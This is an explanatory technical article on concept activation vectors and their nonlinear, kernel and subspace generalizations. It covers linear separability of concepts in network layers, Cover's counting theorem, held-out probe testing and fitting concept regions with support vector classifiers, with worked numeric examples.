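# Nonlinear, kernel and subspace generalizations of concept activation vectors

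## Concept activation vectors and the assumption of a single direction

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal state that represents a human concept, such as "striped" or "red". CAVs are used in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because the pixels an image classifier takes in and the numbers it computes from them don't match the things a person would mention when explaining why a picture shows a zebra. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for relating a network's output to such concepts. The user supplies pictures that show the concept, a simple classifier finds the direction in a layer that separates them from other pictures, and a derivative measures how the network's output responds to a small step in that direction. The paper circulated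 from November 2017 and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018, so most later work cites it as 2018.

Using a concept activation vector assumes that one direction per concept is enough. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the direction with a region that has a curved boundary, and *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) lets the direction change from one input to the next. Other, more scattered work keeps the geometry linear but gives each concept several directions. The benefits of each approach, and the loss of readability, depend on what people use the single vector for.

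### From a concept set to a vector

A network that sorts animal pictures into tigers, zebras, lions and cows can be split in two at one of its layers. The first part, g, turns a picture x into a list of numbers h = g(x), called the activation. The second part, l, turns h into one output per class, so the whole network is f(x) = l(g(x)). Each picture's activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in h. For example, a convolutional layer with 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid gives a space of 100,352 dimensions.

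To define the concept "striped", the user collects pictures with stripes (the positives) and pictures without (the negatives), which together form the concept set. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its classes. The set can be small. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to test whether a network linked dumbbells with arms.

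The concept activation vector depends on the choice of negatives. Training on stripes against random photographs gives a different boundary from training on stripes against dots and meshes, which separates stripes from other textures. Even with random negatives, the vector varies slightly with each draw. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) showed in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures.

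A linear classifier with weight vector w and constant b is then trained to make w · h + b positive for the striped pictures and negative for the others. The points where this sum is zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the activation space. The CAV is w, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points to the striped side. The network stays fixed while the classifier is trained. A classifier trained this way on a layer's activations is called a probe.

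Researchers compute concept activation vectors with several linear methods. The original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, which maximizes the margin between the two classes, and logistic regression is also common. *ConEx* (2026), which draws heat maps of the pixels behind a decision, skips the classifier and subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average 46-fold speed-up for this shortcut.

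### Three jobs for one vector

People use the finished vector for three jobs: detecting the concept, moving towards more of it, and scoring a class.

The most direct use of a CAV is to detect its concept in a new picture, from the sign of w · h + b. Kim and colleagues also ranked pictures by the angle between their activations and a CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the association with suits and ties. They also found that probes detected colours easily throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and other more abstract concepts rose in the higher layers.

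Moving an activation towards a concept relies on the fact that w · h + b grows fastest in the direction of w. Adding a small multiple of w to the activation for an image of a cow should therefore yield the activation for a slightly more striped cow. Kim and colleagues also optimised images to activate the vector as strongly as possible, which produced recognisable patterns for "knitted texture" and for two dog breeds. Others add such vectors to a model's activations while it runs to push its output towards a trait, which is known as steering.

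Let lₖ(h) be the output for class k, say zebra, which the second half of the network computes from the layer's activations h. Its gradient ∇lₖ(h) lists how fast the output changes with each number in the layer. With w scaled to length one, the product ∇lₖ(h) · w is the output's rate of change along the CAV, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity. Suppose the layer has two numbers and w = (0.8, 0.6). A zebra picture with gradient (2, −1) has sensitivity 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a small step towards "striped" raises its zebra output. A picture with gradient (0.5, −1) has sensitivity −0.2, so the same step lowers it. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's pictures whose sensitivity is positive. If 83 of 100 zebra pictures have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.83. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect on the class output.

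The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which adding the concept moves the activation. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. Stripes add 1 to the first, and an unrelated property such as brightness adds the same random amount n to both. The activation is then (n, n) without stripes and (1 + n, n) with them. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the brightness and leaves 0 or 1, so its weight vector w points along (1, −1). But adding stripes moves the activation along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. If the zebra output equaled the second number, stripes would not affect it, but the sensitivity computed with w would be negative.

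Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found this divergence in real networks. They built datasets in which they could insert a concept, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and took the difference between an image's activations with and without it as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear support vector machine were, although the support vector machine separated the examples better. Higher probe accuracy is thus evidence about detection, and a further argument is needed to extend it to the other two jobs. This matters for the nonlinear methods because the case for them rests largely on accuracy.

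### What a single direction takes for granted

Detecting a concept with a single direction requires one flat boundary to separate examples that have the concept from those that don't. This fails if, for example, tigers and zebras form two clusters with lions and cows in between. Moving activations along the direction to add the concept requires "more striped" to be the same direction for a cow as for a tiger. The class score depends on both assumptions, because it uses the same w to compute the sensitivity for every picture.

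The general form of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) defines it as the claim that neural networks represent concepts linearly, and regards it as largely confirmed for large language models. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, describes vectors as the standard way to represent concepts, but argues that they have shortcomings.

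How well the hypothesis holds seems to depend on the kind of concept. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a single direction often suffices for steering yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a language model refuses a request. But "animals" and "countries" each have many subcategories and members, and the days of the week tend to lie on a circle, where no direction means "more weekday". The paper considers shapes ranging from sets of directions and flat subspaces to clouds of points and curved surfaces, and stresses that nobody knows beforehand which shape, or how many dimensions, a given concept will need.

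*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in models that generate images from text, the average activations for a graded attribute do not lie along a straight line, even though a single direction seems a natural fit for concepts that come in degrees. The experiment averaged the activations at each level of an attribute, drew a straight line from the lowest level to the highest, and measured how far the levels in between fell from it, on a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means a displacement at right angles to it. Every intermediate level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7. The line and the measurements came from separate batches of generated images, so the bend is not an artefact of fitting and testing on the same images.

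This is fairly strong evidence that those models do not represent those attributes with one fixed direction, but it is weaker evidence that the representations are curved, because any five points lie in a flat subspace of four dimensions or fewer.

### How the richer representations divide the jobs

Methods that represent a concept as a region start by detecting the concept. A linear classifier gives each number in the layer its own weight, which stays the same for every picture. A kernel classifier instead keeps some of the user's examples and measures how similar a new activation is to each of them. It then adds up the similarities, counting positive examples for the concept and negative examples against it. The function that measures similarity is called the kernel. The most common one, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, equals 1 for two identical activations and falls towards 0 as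 they move apart.

A new zebra then counts as striped because it lies near the zebras in the concept set, and a new tiger because it lies near the tigers. Nothing requires the two groups to be on the same side of a plane. The boundary can curve around wherever the positives happen to be, and the part of the activation space inside it is the concept activation region. (With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, the sum collapses into a single weight vector and the boundary is flat again.)

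A curved boundary has no single perpendicular, so there is no one direction in which to move every activation. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore changed the class score as well. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region, so if 95 of 100 zebras do, the score is 0.95. This measures overlap instead of sensitivity. The calculation doesn't use the second half of the network, l, so a high score shows that zebra activations lie where striped ones do, but not whether the zebra output depends on it. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that activations can still be moved locally, because the slope of the difference between the average similarity to the positives and to the negatives gives a different concept vector at each point.

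Concept gradients begin at the other end and keep sensitivity. Bai and colleagues train a second model, usually a nonlinear one, to predict the concept, and take its gradient at the picture in question. That gradient is the direction in which stripes increase for this picture. Comparing it with the gradient of the class output gives an estimate of how much the output changes per unit of the concept. If the concept model happens to be linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the concept gradient equals the conceptual sensitivity up to a positive scale factor. The signs agree, so the TCAV score would agree too. In that sense the method contains the original as a special case. But the user no longer has one arrow to look at, to sort pictures by or to add to an activation. (The preprint dates from August 2022; later papers tend to cite the 2023 version.)

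A concept subspace is still linear but can have more than one dimension. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define it as the span of a set of basis vectors, meaning all sums of their multiples. An image then has several coordinates for the concept, whereas a CAV gives it one number. For stripes, one coordinate might track width and another orientation, though the axes may not correspond to anything we can name. A linear probe on the coordinates can still detect the concept. Moving an activation now requires choosing where in the subspace to move it, and a class score needs a rule for combining several sensitivities into one.

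### Why accuracy needs held-out examples

All of these methods contain a classifier or something like one, and a classifier's accuracy on its own training examples is weak evidence that it has learned the concept. This is true even of linear classifiers. In a space of 399 or more dimensions, some hyperplane will separate 400 points in general position under any labelling. Convolutional layers typically have far more dimensions than that, so a linear probe trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples could reach 100 per cent accuracy even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen set of images still produces a CAV, and they measured the accuracy of their probes on a separate test set a third the size of the training set.

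Kernel classifiers increase the risk of overfitting because they can memorise the training examples even in a layer with few dimensions. If the kernel's similarity falls off very fast with distance, the classifier labels only the immediate surroundings of each positive example as "striped". Its training accuracy is perfect, but a new zebra that lands between the positive examples gets no support from any of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar show a milder case with handwritten digits and concepts such as "loop". The Matérn kernel classified every training example correctly, but the RBF kernel did better on validation examples. They recommend choosing the kernel by its performance on validation examples.

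Subspace methods need held-out data for both the subspace and the probe that tests it. Naowarat and colleagues used one part of their data to estimate the subspace, another to train the probe, and a third to measure the probe's accuracy. This split exposed a weakness in LEACE, a method that removes a concept from a layer's activations. LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can recover the concept from what remains, but only if the subspace and probe use the same data. On unseen data, probes could still recover some of the concept.

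## Testing whether a concept is linearly separable in a layer

A concept is linearly separable in a layer when one hyperplane puts all of its positive examples on one side and all of its negative examples on the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar see no reason to expect this, because the network is trained on class labels, not concept labels. They illustrate this with a layer that separates tigers, zebras, lions and cows from one another but not striped animals from unstriped ones. Their drawing has no coordinates, but adding some makes the claim easy to check by hand.

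### Four animals in two dimensions

Suppose the layer holds only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the pictures of each animal cluster tightly around one point, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates the tigers from the other animals, because the sum is 2 for tigers, 0 for lions and cows, and −2 for zebras. Similar lines separate each of the other animals from the rest, so the rest of the network can classify all four without error.

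No line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones. A linear probe would need w · h + b to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding these two conditions cancels w and gives 2b > 0. It would also need w · h + b to be negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives 2b < 0, a contradiction. A line can classify at most three of the four clusters correctly, for instance by labelling only the tigers as striped. If the animals are equally common, its accuracy is then 75 per cent.

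The shortcut of subtracting mean activations does worse. Tigers and zebras average to (0, 0), and so do lions and cows, so the difference is the zero vector. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, approaches a multiple of this difference as the penalty grows. In the four-animal layout, ridge regression gives the zero vector whatever the penalty. With real pictures, the two averages would not be exactly equal, so the difference would be a short vector in an arbitrary direction. Once scaled to length one, it would look like any other CAV.

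The layer does carry the information about stripes. The product h₁ × h₂ is 1 for both striped animals and −1 for the other two, and an RBF kernel, which depends on the distance between points, would also separate them easily. A user could miss the problem if all the positives in the concept set are zebras. A line then separates them perfectly from the negatives, but the resulting "striped" vector detects zebras rather than stripes and will miss every tiger.

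### Why a wider layer often avoids the problem

In the example, "striped" fails to be linearly separable only because the four clusters lie in one plane. Suppose the layer has a third number, h₃, which is 1 for cows and 0 for the other animals. The sum −h₁ + h₂ − 4h₃ + 1 is then 1 for tigers and zebras and −1 for lions and cows, so one extra dimension makes "striped" linearly separable. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) makes the same point about exclusive or (XOR), the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR has the same layout as the animals.

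In general, if the class centres are affinely independent, every grouping of them is linearly separable, including groupings that nobody would think of as a concept. Three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line, four if they don't lie in one plane, and so on. For such points, the equations w · c + b = t, one for each centre c, can be solved for w and b whatever the targets t are. Setting the targets to 1 for the classes with the concept and −1 for the rest gives a hyperplane that separates them.

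For every grouping of k classes to be linearly separable, the layer needs at least k − 1 dimensions. A layer with 2,048 dimensions has more than enough for the centres of 1,000 classes. If a layer of d dimensions has more than d + 1 classes, at least one grouping cannot be linearly separable, though that grouping may not correspond to a named concept.

Having room is not quite enough, because real clusters have width. With h₃ = 1 for cows, the best separating plane passes about 0.24 from each of the four centres. If h₃ were only 0.1 for cows, the centres would still be linearly separable, but the best plane would pass 0.025 from each of them, so a picture could end up on the wrong side by straying only that far from its centre. The failure that Crabbé and van der Schaar describe therefore requires a narrow layer, a large number of classes, or clusters wide compared with the distance between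 them along the useful direction.

### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can produce

In a wide layer, the danger is that a hyperplane will separate almost any two sets of examples. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can produce. Later authors usually cite his 1965 paper for this result and call it Cover's theorem.

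The theorem needs the points to be in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane (in two dimensions, no three on a line). There are 2^N ways to label N points as positive or negative. For hyperplanes with a constant term b, the number of labellings that some hyperplane can produce is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Cover's own formula covers hyperplanes through the origin. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives this version, as an upper limit that holds for any points. For four points in the plane it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. In the four-animal layout the two missing labellings are "tigers and zebras against lions and cows" and its reverse.

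*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds one point at a time. Suppose a hyperplane produces some labelling of N points, and a new point is added. If a hyperplane that produces this labelling can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly to either side gives the new point either label, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Requiring a hyperplane to pass through a fixed point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that double equals the number possible for N points in d − 1 dimensions. The count for N + 1 points in d dimensions is therefore the count for N points in d dimensions plus the count for N points in d − 1 dimensions. For example, adding a fourth point in the plane gives 8 + 6 = 14 labellings.

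If N is at most d + 1, the sum equals 2^N, and a hyperplane can produce every labelling. If N = 2(d + 1), it can produce exactly half of them. For larger N, the share drops quickly, at least when d is large. Cover expressed this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

The last block of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 channels, and averaging each channel over the image gives an activation of 2,048 numbers. With the 400 examples per concept that Crabbé and van der Schaar used, far fewer than 2,049, the earlier warning about coin-toss labels applies to such a layer. Half of the possible labellings become impossible only at 4,098 examples. Perfect training accuracy is very common in practice. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports it for all 148 concepts tested.

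These figures assume that the activations are in general position, which may not be true. According to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020), if the points lie in a subspace, the theorem still applies with the subspace's dimension in place of the layer's. If the 2,048 numbers varied in only 100 independent directions, a hyperplane could separate almost none of the labellings of 400 points, so a perfect fit would be unlikely by chance. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the result to data made up of several low-dimensional pieces, some of them curved. For classifiers without a constant term, the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any one piece spans. A one-dimensional curve that bends through 50 directions counts as 50 here. It is therefore hard to tell from a layer's width how easily a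 linear probe can memorise its training data, but refitting the probe on shuffled labels tests this directly.

Cover also showed that two hyperplanes can both fit all the training examples yet put a new point on opposite sides. He called such a point ambiguous. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. So when a CAV is fitted to 400 examples in 2,048 dimensions, its predictions on new pictures depend partly on the fitting method, such as choosing the widest margin. That rule works well when the positives lie close together. Cover's analysis left out this "bunching according to category", which is what a probe is meant to detect.

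### A test on held-out examples

A fair test compares the best linear probe with the best nonlinear probes on examples that were not used to train or select any of them.

1. Collect equal numbers of positives and negatives, so that guessing scores 50 per cent, and set some aside before fitting anything. Every kind of example should appear in both parts: if only the test set contains tigers, the test measures something else. Crabbé and van der Schaar drew their 400 examples from the network's training data and a balanced set of 100 test examples from its test data.
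2. Tune the linear probe. Choose the strength of its penalty on large weights with validation examples taken from the training part. For very wide layers, reduce the number of features first. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, suggest keeping a fixed random subset or averaging each channel over the picture.
3. Fit an RBF probe and a small neural network to the same examples, and tune them with the same care. A very wide RBF kernel behaves almost like a linear classifier, so a well-tuned RBF probe should rarely be much worse than the linear one.
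4. Run all the probes on the same test examples, and look at those where exactly one of two probes is right.
5. Repeat with growing training sets, for example 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples, and plot both accuracies.
6. Repeat the whole procedure at several layers, with fresh draws of the concept set, and once with shuffled labels.

The second step matters because a poorly tuned linear probe can make a concept look nonlinear. According to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, this can happen because logistic regression without a penalty has no finite best solution when the training examples are linearly separable. The weights grow without limit, and different optimisers end up with significantly different directions.

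The comparison in the fourth step needs more test examples than people tend to use. If a linear probe gets 90 of 100 test examples right, its accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points, so its true accuracy could easily be 85 or 95 per cent. Suppose an RBF probe gets 93 right on the same examples, correcting five of the linear probe's mistakes and making two new ones. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as five to two about 45 per cent of the time. With 1,000 test examples and the same proportions, the split would be 50 to 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. Repeating the experiment with new draws also helps, and Crabbé and van der Schaar did so ten times per concept on two of their three datasets.

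The learning curve helps distinguish a nonlinear concept from a shortage of data. In the four-animal layout, the linear probe would level off at 75 per cent however many pictures it got, while the RBF probe would approach 100. If the held-out gap between the probes is still narrowing at the largest training size, more examples would probably shrink it further. Once the training set is many times larger than the number of dimensions, the linear probe can no longer memorise arbitrary labels, so its training accuracy is also informative.

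According to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, a linear probe may have low accuracy because the network doesn't represent the concept or because it represents it nonlinearly. If a nonlinear probe does well, that supports the second explanation. If it also does badly, the concept may be missing from the layer, or the examples may be too few or badly labelled.

A nonlinear probe can succeed even if the network has not learned the concept. As Alain and Bengio point out, no layer can hold more information about the label than the input does, so a flexible enough probe with enough data could find stripes in the raw pixels. Running the same probes on the input and on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the result comes from what the network has learned. Crabbé and van der Schaar also used a permutation test, which compares a probe's accuracy with that of probes fitted to shuffled labels.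 All their concept classifiers passed at the 5 per cent level, except some at two layers of the network that classified birds. Passing this test shows that a probe does better than guessing, but gives little evidence about whether the boundary needs to curve.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, propose a more detailed measure than accuracy. Among all half-spaces that contain every positive example, it finds the one that contains the fewest negatives. The score is 1 minus that number of negatives divided by the number of positives. With one picture of each animal, any half-plane containing the tiger and the zebra also contains the point midway between them. That point is also midway between the lion and the cow, so the half-plane must contain at least one of those two. The score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, compared with a best accuracy of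 0.75. Swapping the positives and negatives can change the score, which helps show whether the positives surround the negatives or the other way round. But one mislabelled positive can greatly lower the score, and in a wide layer it reaches 1 on the training examples for the same reason that training accuracy does.

### Concepts likely to fail

The standard difficult case is exclusive or, where a concept holds when exactly one of two conditions does. An ordinary "or" is linearly separable if the two features each have their own direction, because one hyperplane can pick out everything that has at least one of them. Of the functions of two yes-or-no variables, only exclusive or and its opposite are not linearly separable, but *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* notes that most functions of many variables are not. This doesn't mean that most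 human concepts are inseparable, since few of the things we have words for are arbitrary combinations of yes-or-no facts.

A related and more common case is a concept that groups several classes. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that they could tie unambiguously to the classes of each network. For handwritten digits, "loop" covers several classes, much as "striped" covers two animals. In their experiments, the RBF probe detected concepts better than the linear one on digits, heartbeats and birds, so a single direction falls short for detection in these cases. These results don't establish that the class centres are arranged like the four animals, since wide clusters in a narrow layer would also produce a gap between the probes.

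A concept that covers the middle of a range, such as "medium-sized", is not linearly separable if the layer represents the quantity along a straight line. A linear probe has one threshold on that line, so it can cut off one end but not isolate the middle. With five equally common sizes, its accuracy on a balanced test of the middle one against the other four is at most 75 per cent. The middle can become separable if the line bends. For example, if the five sizes are at (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), the line h₂ = 0.5 separates the middle one from the rest. The curved paths that *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* found for graded attributes in image generators may therefore make the middle levels easier for a linear probe to detect, although they break the assumption that there is one direction for "more".

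In one experiment, a linear classifier also worked for middle ranges. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict death from prostate cancer, using data on 171,942 men. The inputs were age, a blood test, the clinical stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which doctors combine into a grade from 1 to 5. The grade itself was not an input. The researchers treated each grade as a concept and fitted a classifier with a linear kernel to the layer before the output, with 250 patients in each concept set. Accuracy on held-out patients was between 90 and 100 per cent for every grade.

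If the network had placed the grades in order along one straight axis, and the other four grades were equally common among the negatives, a linear probe could have reached at most 75 per cent accuracy for grade 3 and 87.5 per cent for grades 2 and 4. Grade 3 is the clearest evidence against a single axis, because even 90 per cent is well above its limit. The paper's main text doesn't give the mix of negatives, and the probe could do better if most of them came from one end of the scale. Still, the simplest explanation is that the layer spreads the grades over more than one direction, perhaps because the two Gleason scores enter the network separately.

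If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, as Appapogu and colleagues report they tend to, a line can separate any single day or run of consecutive days from the rest. "Weekend" is therefore linearly separable, but "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" is not. By Cover's formula, a line can produce 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44 of the 128 possible groupings. A linear probe for "Tuesday" could score very well on held-out text, but its accuracy would not reveal the circle. A single direction would not work for moving activations from each day to the next, because the direction from Monday to Tuesday differs from the direction from Thursday to Friday. A concept can thus pass the test for detection and still need more than one direction for the other uses of a CAV.

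### How separability changes with depth

The practice of comparing several layers comes from work on classes. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term "probe" for such classifiers, fitted one after each of the 16 blocks of a trained ResNet-50 to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first block, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. The researchers averaged each channel over the image, and blocks widen with depth from 256 channels to 2,048, so the later probes had more inputs. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so width doesn't explain all of the drop.

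Some of the improvement doesn't require training. In a small network for handwritten digits, probes on untrained layers with random weights cut the test error from 8 to 2 per cent. Most of that came from the first ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Wei and colleagues prove that linear separability doesn't change under a linear map that loses no information, with or without a shift. Any gain therefore has to come from the nonlinear operations.

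Later papers also found that linear separability rises with depth. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) found this even in networks trained one layer at a time, but also found that separability is not the only thing that makes a layer a good input for the next one. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) found the same rise, and in most cases the hidden layers became more separable than the raw data after a few rounds of training. In a network first pretrained without labels, the pretraining did not increase linear separability, but the training with labels that followed quickly did.

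That last result is a reason not to assume that the pattern for classes also holds for concepts. Training with labels makes the labelled classes easier to separate, but a concept has no labels in training. It may become easier to separate if it aligns with the classes, and harder if the network gives similar activations to images that differ only in the concept. For example, training a network to recognise cars does little to keep red and blue cars separable in its last layers.

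Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the accuracy of their RBF probes seemed to increase with depth, as it does for classes, while the linear probes fell furthest behind in the deepest layers. They explain this with Cover's theorem, because the deeper layers of their networks are narrower and linear separation often fails once the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of concept examples. This explains well why a linear probe can't fit its training examples in a narrow layer, but less well why linear probes did better on held-out examples in the wide early layers, where a hyperplane could have fitted any labels. Since depth and width changed together in these networks, projecting every layer to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probes would show how much of the linear probes' disadvantage comes from width alone.

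## Fitting a concept region with a kernel classifier

If a nonlinear probe is more accurate than a well-tuned linear one on held-out examples, the flat boundary is limiting accuracy, and the user has a reason to try a curved one. Crabbé and van der Schaar assume something weaker than linear separability and fit a standard kernel classifier to the concept set.

### Concept smoothness

They call the assumption concept smoothness, and adapted it from semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. A concept is smooth in a layer if someone can divide the activation space into two parts that meet these conditions:

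- One part, the concept activation region, contains far more positives than negatives.
- The other part contains far more negatives than positives.
- Two activations that lie close together, where activations are dense, fall in the same part.

The four-animal layout, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), meets all of them. The region for "striped" doesn't have to be in one piece, so it can be one disc around the tigers and another around the zebras.

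Crabbé and van der Schaar treat linear separability as the special case in which a hyperplane divides the two parts, which is true if there is a gap between the positives and the negatives. But a hyperplane can also separate them by running through the middle of a dense cluster, which puts close neighbours on opposite sides and breaks the last condition. Smoothness therefore allows more boundary shapes than linear separability does, but restricts more tightly where the boundary may run.

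The definition sets no thresholds for "close", "dense" or "far more", so nobody can check it directly. In a layer with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, almost no region is dense, and the last condition rules out very little. In practice, the test is whether a classifier built on similarity predicts the concept correctly for new examples.

### Concept density

Given a kernel κ, N positives with activations p₁ to p_N and N negatives with activations n₁ to n_N, the concept density at an activation h is the average similarity to the positives minus the average similarity to the negatives:

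ρ(h) = (1/N) [κ(h, p₁) + … + κ(h, p_N)] − (1/N) [κ(h, n₁) + … + κ(h, n_N)]

The density is the average similarity to the positives minus the average similarity to the negatives, so unlike an ordinary density, it can be negative. In an example with one picture of each animal, the tiger and zebra are the positives and the lion and cow are the negatives. Similarity is given by the RBF kernel κ = exp(−0.5 d²), where d is the distance between two activations. The tiger has a similarity of 1 to itself. Its squared distance to the zebra is 8, which gives a similarity of exp(−4) = 0.018, and its squared distance to the lion and to the cow is 4, which gives exp(−2) = 0.135. Its average similarity is 0.509 to the positives and 0.135 to the negatives, so the density at the tiger is about +0.37. By symmetry, the density is also +0.37 at the zebra, and −0.37 at the lion and the cow. The centre (0, 0)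 is equally far from all four animals, so the density there is 0.

For this layout the sum simplifies to

ρ(h) = 2 exp(−1 − (h₁² + h₂²)/2) × sinh(h₁) × sinh(h₂).

Sinh has the same sign as its argument, so the density is positive exactly where h₁ and h₂ have the same sign, a rule that no straight line could express.

The density can be near zero for two reasons. At the centre, the positive and negative examples cancel out. At (4, 4), the density is only 0.00006 because the point is far from every example. It is still positive, so a rule based only on the sign would label this point "striped", just as it would the tiger.

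### From the density to a support vector classifier

The simplest region is the set of points where the density is positive, a rule called a Parzen window classifier. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that classifying a point this way requires its similarity to every example in the concept set, so the computation grows with the size of the set. They therefore define the region with a support vector classifier, which usually needs only some of the examples.

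The support vector classifier is also more accurate, because the density depends on the mix of positives. Suppose 180 of 200 positives are zebras and 20 are tigers, while the negatives are half lions and half cows. The average similarity of a tiger to the positives falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.116. Its average similarity to the negatives is still 0.135, so the density at the tiger is −0.02, and the Parzen rule labels every tiger unstriped.

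A support vector classifier gives each example its own weight and adds a constant:

s(h) = α₁ κ(h, p₁) + … + α_N κ(h, p_N) − α′₁ κ(h, n₁) − … − α′_N κ(h, n_N) + β

The region consists of the points where s(h) is positive. Setting every weight to 1/N and β to zero gives back the density. The fitting procedure instead chooses the weights that maximise

(sum of all weights) − ½ × (sum over all pairs i, j of yᵢ yⱼ αᵢ αⱼ κ(hᵢ, hⱼ)),

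where α now runs over the weights of positives and negatives alike, and y is +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. No weight may be negative, and the weights of the positives must add up to the same total as those of the negatives. The usual "soft-margin" version also caps each weight at a constant C, which limits the influence of any one example, such as a mislabelled picture.

Giving weight to two similar examples with the same label increases the sum over pairs and so lowers the objective, while the objective rises if their labels are opposite. Examples near the boundary therefore tend to get most of the weight, and many examples deep inside a cluster get zero weight. The examples with nonzero weight are the support vectors.

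In the four-animal layout, the best solution gives each animal a total weight of 1.34 and sets β to zero, so s is +1 at the tigers and zebras and −1 at the lions and cows. This doesn't change with 180 zebras and 20 tigers, because the total weight of 1.34 can be split among the 20 tigers. The classifier therefore gets the tigers right, unlike the density.

It can't do this for a cluster that is missing from the concept set. If the positives are all zebras, the same calculation gives a tiger a score of −0.59. The constant β is then −0.40, and it alone determines the sign of the score far from the examples, where all the RBF similarities are close to zero. Every remote activation therefore falls outside the region here, but if β were positive, they would all fall inside it, however little they resembled a striped picture. Checking the total similarity to the positives as well as the sign of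 s would reveal such cases.

### The fitting algorithm

1. Run the positives and negatives through the first part of the network, g, and record their activations.
2. Label each activation 1 if it comes from a positive and 0 if it comes from a negative.
3. Choose a kernel and fit a support vector classifier to the labelled activations.
4. To test a new picture x, compute g(x) and check whether s(g(x)) is positive.

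The fit does not use the second part of the network, l, or its class labels. The region depends on which examples the user draws, as do the vectors that Wenkmann and Garreau studied.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used the support vector classifier in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, with its default settings. These are an RBF kernel exp(−γd²), a cap of C = 1, and

γ = 1 / (number of features × variance of all the numbers in the training activations).

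The data for the four animals have two features and a variance of 1, so γ is 0.5, as in the worked example. With one picture of each animal, the weights would reach the cap of 1 and the score at the tiger would be 0.75 instead of 1, but its sign would still be correct.

The default γ scales the kernel to the layer. Averaged over pairs of training examples, γd² is about 2 or less whatever the number of dimensions, so the average similarity stays at roughly 0.135 or more. A fixed γ that suits a layer of five numbers could make nearly all similarities vanish in a layer of 2,048. However, the variance of all the numbers, which sets the default, also includes differences between the average levels of the channels. If these differences are large, γ becomes very small and the classifier behaves almost like a linear one.

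The fitted region is harder to summarise than a vector because it consists of the activations and weights of its support vectors, which could be all 400 examples. But a user can list the examples that contribute most to a picture's score, and a layperson may find "it counts as striped because it resembles these six zebras" more meaningful than an angle in a 2,048-dimensional space.

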